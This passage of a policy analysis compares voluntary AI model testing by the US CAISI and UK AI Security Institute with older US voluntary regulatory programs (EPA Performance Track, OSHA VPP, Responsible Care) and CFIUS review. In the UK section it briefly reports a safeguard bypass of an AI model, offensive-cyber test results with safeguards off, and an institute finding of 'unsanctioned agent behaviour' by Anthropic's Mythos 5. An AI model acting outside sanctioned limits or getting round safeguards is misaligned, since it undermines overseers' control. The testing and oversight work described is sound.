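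### Taking part under threat

The directive came even though Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI and had let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards before release. Voluntary review gave the company no certificate, notice period or promise that officials would discuss new findings before acting on them. But Anthropic's work with government testers probably helped it get the controls lifted, since it already knew people at CAISI who could test the repaired safeguards.

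The directive also gave other developers more reason to comply with government requests. Before June 12, they could only guess how likely and how severe a penalty for refusing would be. Since then, they have seen the government take Anthropic's flagship model off the market in an afternoon, weeks after the company had filed to sell shares to the public. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 about two weeks after the directive. It might have agreed anyway, since it had cooperated with government testers since 2024, but its consent is no longer good evidence that it considered the request reasonable.

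The same pressure can make safety testing less candid. A developer may hesitate to look for flaws, or invite outsiders to look, if a single report can get its product shut down. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass, as security researchers normally do, but the government acted before Anthropic had finished responding. Staying silent is also risky, because a customer or competitor may report the same flaw first. Anthropic responded by promising the government more information and starting a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. A smaller company that could not survive 19 days without its main product might decide to show testers as little as possible.

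Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Such a law would formally be more coercive than voluntary review, but developers would know in advance which findings could lead to a ban and how to answer them. Anthropic knew neither when it received the call on June 12.

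## The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has none of the powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. It can't order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or withdraw a product. Even so, it had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI.

### Access by consent

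The institute's access to models dates from the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where developers agreed to submit new models for testing. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee was worried by a Politico story about models the institute had been unable to test before release. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to "publicly name" developers that held models back, according to Tech Monitor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach.

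Conservative and Labour governments have both left the institute's review of frontier models voluntary. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, claims that the government once promised to make the institute a statutory body. But when asked about statutory powers in a written question in July 2025, the junior minister Feryal Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

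Developers have kept joining anyway. Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that Microsoft signed an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026 alongside its American one. In the bargaining model described earlier, the British background threat is weak because refusing carries no penalty and legislation has never looked imminent. A developer therefore joins mainly for benefits such as expert testing and a good reputation, and officials can't add many unwelcome demands before it leaves. This protects developers against mission creep but leaves the institute with little to bargain with when a developer says no.

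The same weakness affects what happens after a test. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic representatives told MPs that their companies would act if UK AISI or the intelligence services brought them convincing evidence that a model was dangerous, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. OpenAI's representative said the company could halt deployment or training, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw the model. Each company would still decide what counted as convincing. Both also warned that they don't fully control models that other firms host.

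### From "Safety" to "Security"

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in 2023 and promised that it would test for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The institute would supply evidence and leave regulation to others. *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025) describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

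Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee (Kyle, 2025). He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed." He also wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because other programs in his department were dealing with them.

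The work on crime was the largest addition. A fraudster doesn't need a frontier model to write convincing messages, so this work could draw the institute toward weaker and cheaper systems. It also brings the testers closer to law enforcement. Loss of human control stayed on the agenda, since Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse.

Kyle changed the institute's purpose, but this was not mission creep, because he was the responsible minister and put the letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, so anyone can compare the institute's later work with it. That October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords a similar list: cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems. The letter's exclusion of free speech is also useful, because a minister who wanted models scored for their political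 opinions would have to contradict a public document. However, Parliament never voted on the new purpose, so another minister could change it with another letter.

One published study comes close to mission creep. The institute's researchers wrote a paper in *Science* on what makes conversational AI persuasive, a subject that Kyle did not mention and that can easily become political. But the subject matters for fraud and foreign influence, and the researchers did not study which opinions a model should express.

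Ministers gave the institute larger tasks in autumn 2026. In the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised it a significant role in shaping technical standards. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and its evaluations to AI companies. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

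Burnham announced these tasks openly too, but they could affect the institute's incentives. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and he asked the institute to publish its letter to him about the growing risks on the same afternoon he argued for it. A finding that models were less dangerous than expected would now undermine the prime minister's main diplomatic project. There is no sign that the institute's testers have exaggerated a result.

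### Testing companies that the government also courts

The government has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day Kyle announced the institute's new name. It signed others with OpenAI that July and with Google DeepMind in December. Such memoranda state intentions and are not binding. Anthropic's covers the use of AI in public services and science, OpenAI's covers public services and investment in infrastructure such as data centers, and Google DeepMind's covers scientific research and education.

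These deals are connected to testing. The OpenAI memorandum also provides for closer work with the AI Security Institute, which has announced its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The institute's website describes it as a directorate of the science and technology department, which signed the government's memoranda. An official who hoped for a new data center could ask colleagues in the same department to soften the wording of a report.

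The published results don't suggest that this has happened to OpenAI or Anthropic. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated cyberattack. The simulated network took five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute described its figures as a lower bound.

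The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority, was more cautious. It said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, since the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and the network had no human defenders. Both statements can be true, because the institute described what the models can do under favorable conditions, while the centre described the danger to a defended company.

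However, a high score on a hacking test also advertises the model as very capable, so findings about misbehavior are better evidence of independence. UK AISI has published one about Anthropic's Mythos 5, describing "unsanctioned agent behaviour," according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute has therefore published unwelcome findings about two companies that have memoranda with the UK government, in a year when CAISI had instructions to stop publishing.

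Its work on Chinese models also looks even-handed. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber capabilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of about four months for GLM-5.2 is at the low end of the institute's four-to-seven-month range. This agreement makes both measurements more credible because the two organizations answer to governments with different interests in Chinese AI.

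Less information is available about Google DeepMind. Narayan confirmed in October that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not say what it had found. UK AISI plans to run further tests on other companies' models, and running the same cyberattack test on every developer's models would be a good check on favoritism.

The largest gap in the public record is the timing of tests. Officials have said that they tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but not how many days they had with it or how long OpenAI waited for the results. There seems to be no complete public list of the models tested, with dates. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether companies with memoranda get faster attention than Meta or xAI.

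Companies can also gain influence in government through the people they hire. Days after the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as the prime minister's representative for the summit (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). By September 2026 he chaired ARIA, a public research funder, and had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan. ARIA doesn't test models, and Onwurah did not claim that Clifford had influenced UK AISI. But he knows how the voluntary arrangement began and now works for one of the companies it covers.

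### The American request to test first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company declined to submit the model to UK AISI. ITPro said this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access. If so, Anthropic treated the institute the same as every other foreign organization.

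On September 24 Politico reported a broader restriction. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out." UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so either American agencies had tested that model first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

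Some of that autumn's events are better confirmed than others:

| Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic and UK AISI's director, both on the record |
| The White House asked to test first | A US official and a British official, both unnamed |
| The White House reversed the request | Nobody on the record at the time of the report |
| UK AISI was testing the latest models in October | Narayan, on the record |

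Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the British official gave the confirmation to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government said only that the institute was still working closely with both companies and with Washington.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models." Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter.

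The institute's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 is the only one confirmed on the record. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the American request to these launches, but neither company replied when ITPro asked for confirmation. If the institute did not evaluate these models before deployment, later access could not fully make up for it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan did not list every model under test, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was now among them.

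The American reason deserves some weight, because officials will want to repair government networks before more people can use a model that finds flaws in them. But it is a weak reason to withhold the model from UK AISI. The institute works closely with Britain's cybersecurity authority, and it had already found serious weaknesses in American models' safeguards that the developers then fixed. A second team testing at the same time might shorten the period of danger.

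The request looks like mission creep in the American scheme. In June, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, drew attention to the exclusive preview that Trump's order gave the US government ahead of any trusted partner. By September, officials were using that priority to decide when an allied government could examine a model, and the public learned of this from a leak. The unpublished framework might authorize this use, but companies and allies outside the briefings could not know.

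It is also unclear whether Washington treated developers evenly. The official explained the policy by saying "they're American companies," but Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are American too. Reports of the original request name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The others may have had no new model to share at the time, or they may have received requests that nobody leaked.

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to comply. But the Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 off the market three months earlier, and a company that ignored the White House would have risked the same treatment. So UK AISI needs consent from the US government as well as the developer, even though the US government is not a party to its agreements.

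### What has limited drift

Funding has helped the institute stick to technical work. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the US center's allocation of about $10 million is roughly one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which would therefore be about $80 million. Narayan says the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. They can build their own difficult tests instead of relying on a developer's, and other institutes use their open-source testing software, Inspect.

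A well-funded institute also attracts new assignments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help British testing firms grow and to help set government purchasing requirements. They acknowledge that this would take "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate," and they warn against turning the institute into a research funder or putting it in charge of AI in public services. But their proposal risks favoritism. If the institute helped write the purchasing requirements, firms already trained on Inspect could have an advantage over equally good competitors that used something else.

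Publication has probably done more than money to limit mission creep, because anyone can compare the institute's reports with Kyle's list. Most of its prominent work in 2026 concerned cyberattacks and the behavior of autonomous systems, which were both on the list. But no law requires the institute to publish, and a developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. Nobody has shown that fear of losing access has softened a finding, though such an effect would be hard to detect from outside.

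Civil-service staffing provides some continuity. The institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties and has kept testing for the same severe dangers. It has had no disruption comparable to the removal of CAISI's director after four days. However, civil servants still answer to ministers, and the institute, as a directorate, has no legal independence.

Parliament's oversight has been uneven. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained in September that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting request. The institute gave evidence on October 13. Developers can also refuse MPs' requests. In December Anthropic declined to give Byrne's committee the unredacted version of an outside report on its use of AI in research, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive. In the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial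 Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called Anthropic's relationship with the British government a "partnership."

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They recommended legislation and a new regulator separate from UK AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This separation would let the institute remain a technical adviser while the regulator made the decisions that companies resent.

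A British power to demand models would be more effective when the developer is reluctant than when the White House is. The committee itself notes that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. If UK AISI had held such a power in September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between a British legal demand and an American request backed by the threat of export controls.

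## US environmental and workplace programs that rewarded volunteers

UK AISI can offer a developer expert testing and good publicity, but it can't excuse the developer from any legal duty. Two older American programs promised volunteers lighter oversight, including fewer routine inspections. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran Performance Track from 2000 to 2009 for factories and other sites that promised to go beyond environmental law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, started its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982 for sites with strong safety systems. Both agencies therefore had to decide which sites deserved the privilege and when to take it away.

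### Joining Performance Track

Individual sites, rather than whole companies, joined Performance Track. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, describe four entry conditions. A site needed an environmental management system, meaning internal procedures for setting environmental goals, checking progress and correcting problems. It needed a record of compliance, with no criminal environmental conviction in the past five years and fewer than three significant violations in the past three years. It also had to keep its local community informed and commit to improvements that the law did not require.

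Sites largely wrote these commitments themselves. A site with 50 or more employees usually chose four areas, such as water use or air emissions, from an EPA list and set a three-year target for each. EPA said the targets should be "significant" but did not define the word.

EPA staff checked each application against compliance databases and consulted regional offices, state officials and the Justice Department. They admitted sites without visiting them first, and over the life of the program they visited about 250 of the 783 that joined.

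In return, EPA made members a low priority for routine inspections, which are visits not prompted by a suspected violation. Members could store hazardous waste for two or three times the normal period, and some could file air pollution reports once a year instead of twice. They also got a flag to fly outside the plant, favorable press releases and meetings with senior officials.

The legal benefits were smaller than this list suggests. States carry out most inspections under federal environmental laws, and EPA could only encourage them to treat members more leniently. By September 2006 fifteen states had agreed to do so, some with conditions. EPA estimated that its regulatory concessions would save members a total of about $700,000 over three years, or about $1,350 per site per year by Coglianese and Nash's estimate. In a 2006 survey that EPA commissioned, these concessions ranked last of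 twelve possible reasons for joining.

The main reward was therefore official approval, which could have commercial value, as trusted-partner status can for a company that gets early access to an AI model. Four investment firms treated membership as a sign of corporate responsibility. But EPA published its entry criteria and its members' names, applications and annual reports, so outsiders could check whether members deserved the approval.

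EPA also kept adding rewards. In 2007, for example, it proposed giving members priority for permits that would let them alter a plant without applying for a new air permit each time. This was not mission creep, because the agency proposed the change in a published rule. Performance Track's problems were mostly about who got and kept the rewards.

### The inspector general's sample

In 2006, the EPA Office of Inspector General examined a random sample of 40 members of the program for its report *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007). The office compared each site's violations and toxic releases with its industry's average, and its progress against its own commitments. The totals vary because some sites lacked the data for some comparisons.

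| Finding | Sites affected | Sites assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Met every commitment after three years | 2 | 30 |
| Reported conditions worse than at entry | 5 | 40 |
| Did worse than the industry average on at least one measure of compliance | 13 | 35 |
| Released more toxic chemicals than the industry average in 2003 | 5 | 27 |
| Increased toxic releases after joining | 4 | 27 |

The first figure looks terrible but is the least important. EPA replied that it had encouraged members to set "stretch" goals that they might not reach, and that the 30 sites had met or exceeded half of their 118 goals. This defense is fair, because members would have set easier goals if EPA had punished every missed one. The 40 sites also improved by an average of 16 percent on what they had promised to improve.

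The compliance figure should also be read with care, because a site counted among the 13 if it did worse than average on any one of four measures. A single notice of violation could be enough. Five of the 13 had no quarters out of compliance in the previous three years, but one maker of transportation equipment had 12, against an industry average of about two.

The inspector general acknowledged that most members did well. In the sample, 22 of the 35 inspected sites had no compliance problems, and 22 of the 27 that reported toxic releases were below their industry's average. But EPA had described its members to the public as "top environmental performers," a higher standard than above average, and some members clearly did not meet it.

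The investigators also looked up all the members in EPA's compliance database. The database listed 500 member sites, more than the official count of 417, because the two lists tracked facilities differently. Twenty sites had current significant violations. Over the previous five years, 126 had received notices of violation and 40 had paid penalties totaling about $6 million. One member had faced 20 formal enforcement actions in that time.

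EPA could have spotted many of the risky members by counting how many quarters each site had been out of compliance. All 20 sites with significant violations were among the 67, out of 500, that had been out of compliance for five or more of the previous twelve or so quarters. EPA's screening did not use this measure.

EPA objected that its databases contained errors and that further research often cleared a member. The investigators had asked regional offices to verify the sampled members' records, and corrected two of those records in the members' favor. They did not verify the industry averages in the same way, so any remaining errors probably made the members look better by comparison.

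### Who joined, and what their records can show

Coglianese and Nash spent several years studying why sites joined, with partial funding from EPA. They examined how the agency screened applicants, surveyed members and nonmembers, and compared five members in detail with five similar sites outside the program. They found little evidence that members outperformed similar sites. Members did value government recognition more and seek out officials and community groups more readily, so Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverts."

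This is consistent with the inspector general's finding that most members beat their industry's average. An industry average includes neglected plants that would never apply, while Coglianese and Nash looked for sites that resembled the members. A well-run plant that joined may have been no cleaner than a well-run plant that stayed out to avoid the paperwork. Coglianese and Nash also stress that members were generally decent environmental actors, so they criticize EPA's claims more than the sites.

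The difference between the two comparisons comes from self-selection, which occurs when the firms that choose to join a program already differ from those that don't. Suppose ten plants make the same product, and five each emit 10 tons of pollution a year while the other five each emit 30. If only the cleaner five join a voluntary program, members will emit a third as much as nonmembers before the program has changed anything.

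Tracking only members over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a cheaper, cleaner solvent comes onto the market and all ten plants cut their emissions by 10 percent. The program can truthfully report that its members went from 10 tons to 9, but they would have made that cut anyway. A better method compares the change among members with the change among nonmembers. In this example both are 10 percent, so the program's effect is zero. Even this method can mislead if the plants that joined had already planned bigger cuts than the rest.

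The inspector general could not make that comparison for Performance Track because many commitments covered unregulated matters, such as energy and water use, which nonmembers had no duty to report. In its final report, EPA credited members with saving 2.87 billion gallons of water, among other gains, but nobody knows how much water similar sites saved without joining.

EPA partly accepted this point, telling the inspector general that it was careful not to attribute members' improvements solely to the program because other factors also encourage responsible behavior. Its public statements were bolder. Stephen Johnson, who led the agency under President George W. Bush, said Performance Track was "delivering impressive environmental results." In The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that the program never achieved any demonstrable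 success. Membership could still have improved some sites in ways that nobody measured.

The same problem affects any claim that voluntary AI review makes developers safer. A company that agrees to have its models tested may already take security more seriously than one that refuses. The vulnerabilities that CAISI and UK AISI found are better evidence than a comparison of members with nonmembers, because the developers repaired specific flaws the testers reported.

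### Responsible Care and the lack of sanctions

Self-selection can also work in the opposite direction, with the dirtier firms joining. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The association required members to adopt codes on pollution, safety and community relations. The government did not run the program or give firms regulatory relief for joining, and in the early years no outside auditor checked whether members followed the codes.

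Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed members and nonmembers in the chemical industry from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They used statistical models to examine which firms took part and whether participants improved faster than nonmembers.

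Participants tended to be dirtier than comparable firms, and they did not improve faster. King and Lenox found some evidence that participants improved more slowly. A dirty plant usually has cheap improvements still available, so participants could be expected to catch up even if the codes did nothing. The likely explanation is that a firm could share in the program's good name without paying for the changes it was supposed to make.

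The study can't rule out other differences between the two groups. Large, well-known chemical companies were more likely to belong to the association, and their plants may have been harder to clean up for reasons the data did not capture. The database relied on companies' own reports and did not cover accidents or worker safety, which the codes also addressed. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that public promises are enough by themselves.

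Responsible Care lacked the government enforcement available to Performance Track and VPP. EPA and OSHA could inspect members, fine them or withdraw their privileges. Their experience shows that an agency with these powers may still hesitate to use them on firms it has praised.

### Entry and oversight at OSHA

OSHA's entry process was stricter than EPA's. To join, a worksite had to have a safety and health management system, commit to continuous improvement and pass an on-site OSHA review. Almost all members held Star, the highest of three ranks. OSHA took members off its routine inspection list but could still investigate accidents and workers' complaints.

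As Coglianese and Nash note, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2009 that despite strict entry requirements, OSHA had let some sites stay in the programs after they stopped being exemplary. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reviewed 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's program files contained no record of what its regional staff had done about the sites' membership after the deaths. Some of the sites had safety violations connected with a death and still kept their status.

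A death at a site is an obvious reason to review whether the site still deserves fewer inspections. It does not prove that the safety system is bad, because refineries and construction sites are dangerous and a good system can fail once. But without a record, neither Congress nor OSHA's national office could tell whether anyone had reviewed the site and cleared it, or had let it stay in the program without a review.

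OSHA kept the programs and continued to praise their members. In June 2012 its deputy assistant secretary told a House subcommittee that participants were "the best of the best." The federal programs grew from 542 member sites in 2000 to 1,588 by October 2013, or more than 2,300 including state-run versions. Growth made close supervision harder because each new site needed continued checks after its entry review.

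### The case for inspecting members less

The inspection privilege made sense for both agencies because they had too few inspectors to visit every site often, and visiting a well-run plant is less likely to prevent harm than visiting a badly run one. EPA hoped to concentrate on poor performers and to give average plants a reason to improve so that they could qualify too. The inspector general found that 73 percent of members had no reported noncompliance in the previous three years, so the agency had good reason to think that most of them needed less attention.

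The savings at EPA were probably small, though. Performance Track had about 417 members at the time of the inspector general's report, and states did most of the inspecting. Running the program took about 28 full-time staff and more than $2 million a year in contracts and grants. Some officials in EPA's regulatory offices questioned spending staff time on special rules for so few plants. OSHA also had to evaluate each applicant on site, which used up some of the staff time it saved on inspections.

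Reducing inspections also weakens the evidence used to justify the reduction. Inspectors find many violations that a company would not report, so a site that nobody visits can build up a clean record whether or not it obeys the law. The inspector general found that 5 of the 40 sampled members, including two chemical plants, had no inspection recorded in the past five years. EPA had accepted these five members as leaders without independent information about their compliance.

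This problem was more of a risk than an established pattern at Performance Track. States largely continued to inspect members, and one EPA assessment found that members received slightly more inspections than nonmembers. The risk would have grown if more states had granted EPA's requests.

### Why members were hard to expel

By January 2007, EPA had asked 45 sites to leave Performance Track. Twenty had not submitted their annual reports, and 25 had inadequate management systems. As of August 2006, EPA had not asked any site to leave because of compliance violations.

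The program's rules explain part of this record. They allowed a member up to two significant violations in three years, so many sites with poor records were still within the limit. EPA also wanted members to find and disclose their own violations, and expelling everyone who did so might have discouraged this. It separately refused to renew 16 memberships because the members had not met program requirements, so it was willing to lose some members.

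But the way Performance Track staff handled doubtful cases suggests some reluctance to count violations against members. When the databases showed a problem at a member site, program staff and contractors made extensive inquiries with regional offices, states and the site itself to find out whether the record was wrong. The inspector general thought the site should have had the burden of proof. An ordinary company has to get an error in its violation record corrected itself, while EPA employees looked for reasons to clear Performance Track members.

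The people running the program had an interest in keeping it large. One of its strategic goals for 2003 to 2008 was to "increase program applicants," and staff recruited likely candidates with phone calls, mailings and talks at trade conferences. The program's planning documents contained no measure of whether members obeyed the law. EPA also reported the program's success by adding up members' environmental gains, so expelling a plant that saved a lot of water but broke air pollution rules would have reduced the total.

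Large organizations had many sites in the program, which could make expelling any one site more awkward. When Performance Track closed, 142 of its 547 members belonged to five organizations, including Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service. EPA offered a special title to companies that had at least a quarter of their American operations in Performance Track or a similar state program and committed to reaching half within five years. Expelling several plants owned by one of these companies would have hurt EPA's plans to grow the program as well as the company's reputation.

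When an agency removes a site for breaking the law, it has to admit that it was wrong to call the site a top performer. Removing a site for a missing report is easier because the agency does not have to revisit that judgment. This may be why all 45 removals were for missing reports or weak management systems, but no public document shows that an official kept a bad member to protect the membership count or the program's image.

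A voluntary program can favor a company without a bribe, a political friendship or any preference for that company if it fails to remove members that no longer qualify. Suppose two plants have the same poor safety record, but only one belongs to VPP. OSHA keeps the nonmember on its routine inspection list and leaves the member off. This exemption is meant for exemplary worksites, and neither plant is one. The member has it only because it qualified in the past and nobody has removed it from the program.

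Performance Track had a mixed result on the favoritism test. Anyone could apply, and many of the members with poor records were within the published limit on violations, though that limit was lenient. But EPA did not apply its rule on annual reports consistently. It told the inspector general that it removed members that failed to report, but the investigators found some that it had not removed, while other sites had lost their membership for the same failure. The agency corrected these cases promptly when told of them, which suggests carelessness more than a wish to protect anyone. Still, the stated criterion did not explain the difference in treatment.

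AI testing bodies could develop the same reluctance. CAISI and UK AISI can point to the number of models they have tested and developers that have signed agreements, and each would look less successful if a major developer left. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so losing one would matter far more than losing one factory out of 547. Officials who depend on a developer's continued cooperation may be slow to say that it no longer deserves their confidence, even though neither body formally exempts its partners from inspection.

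### The end of Performance Track

EPA originally planned a second, more demanding tier of the program but never completed it. Officials were unsure what to require, and some worried that a higher tier would imply that existing members were not at the top. Raising the requirements would probably also have reduced membership. Coglianese and Nash found that when EPA offers larger rewards in a voluntary program, it also tends to demand more of participants, and fewer sites join. A program with valuable privileges and careful screening was therefore likely to stay small, which made it a poor substitute for ordinary regulation.

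In December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a front-page investigation of Performance Track. It quoted Lisa Jackson calling the program "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value." Six days later, President-elect Obama chose her to lead EPA. On March 16, 2009, she announced that the program would end, saying it had been developed in a different era, and it was formally terminated on May 14.

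Jackson's decision removed every member at once, including the many with good records. EPA had marked members in its compliance database so that enforcement staff would know which sites were entitled to special treatment. After the program closed, EPA deleted the marks, and former members went back to the same inspection priority as other sites.

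## US foreign investment review and the growth of its scope

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investment in American businesses for national security risks. It can assure a company that the government won't later undo a deal, which is more valuable than the lighter inspection and flag that Performance Track offered volunteers. For most of CFIUS's history, no law required companies to notify it. Its scope has grown since 1975, partly because Congress voted to widen it and partly because officials came to see more things as national security matters.

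### Why companies filed

A company that files a notice tells CFIUS about the buyer, the American business and the terms of the deal. If officials have no unresolved concerns, the deal gets a "safe harbor." In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS explains that neither it nor the president will then review the deal again, unless the company misled officials or seriously broke an agreement with them. Unfiled deals have no such protection, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) warned that the government could unwind them after they had closed, even though filing was voluntary.

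This is a background threat of the kind described earlier. A forced sale costs a buyer so much more than filing that even a small chance of one can be reason enough to file. Most buyers who don't file never hear from the government. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of unfiled deals that it might have had power to review, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. But the risk depends on the buyer and the purchase, so a Chinese company buying land beside an air base has far more reason to file than a Canadian company buying a bakery.

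After a filing, CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and can add a 45-day investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The process can take up to 105 days, or 120 if officials use the one extension the law allows in extraordinary circumstances. CFIUS can impose conditions itself, but only the president can block a deal.

Presidents rarely do so. CFIUS counts nine presidential decisions between 2016 and 2025, against 2,263 notices. These figures understate the committee's power, because companies often abandon deals before the president decides. In 2025 the parties to seven notices did so after officials either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions the companies would not accept.

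### What Congress added

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, mainly to monitor foreign investment. It had no power to stop a deal until Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment* describes the amendment as giving the president authority to block foreign acquisitions. President Reagan delegated the investigations to CFIUS. The factors Congress listed for judging a deal concerned military supply, such as whether American industry, if partly controlled by foreigners, could still produce what the armed forces needed.

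The next large change followed a political fight over Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, which tried in 2006 to take over commercial operations at six American ports. Jackson (2009), in *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, writes that CFIUS had worked in relative obscurity until this deal brought it under close scrutiny. A later edition, the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), also cites changed security concerns after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, Congress told officials to consider critical infrastructure, energy assets and critical technologies. It also wrote the committee into law, 32 years after Ford created it.

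Until 2018 CFIUS could generally review a deal only if it gave a foreign buyer control of an American business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of that year let it also review some minority investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as well as real estate deals near military bases, ports and other sensitive sites. Congress also made filing, which had been voluntary, mandatory for some investments. For these, companies must now submit at least a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days.

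| Year | Full notices | Declarations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | Not yet available | 172 |
| 2018 | 229 | 20 | 249 |
| 2020 | 187 | 126 | 313 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 440 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 325 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 347 |

Filings more than doubled in the six years to 2022 and have since fallen by about a fifth. The totals overstate the number of deals, because a deal counts twice if the company withdraws its notice and files again, or files a declaration and then a notice. Companies refiled 51 of the notices from 2025. The counts also depend on how much foreigners want to invest, so the fall after 2022 doesn't mean officials narrowed their interests.

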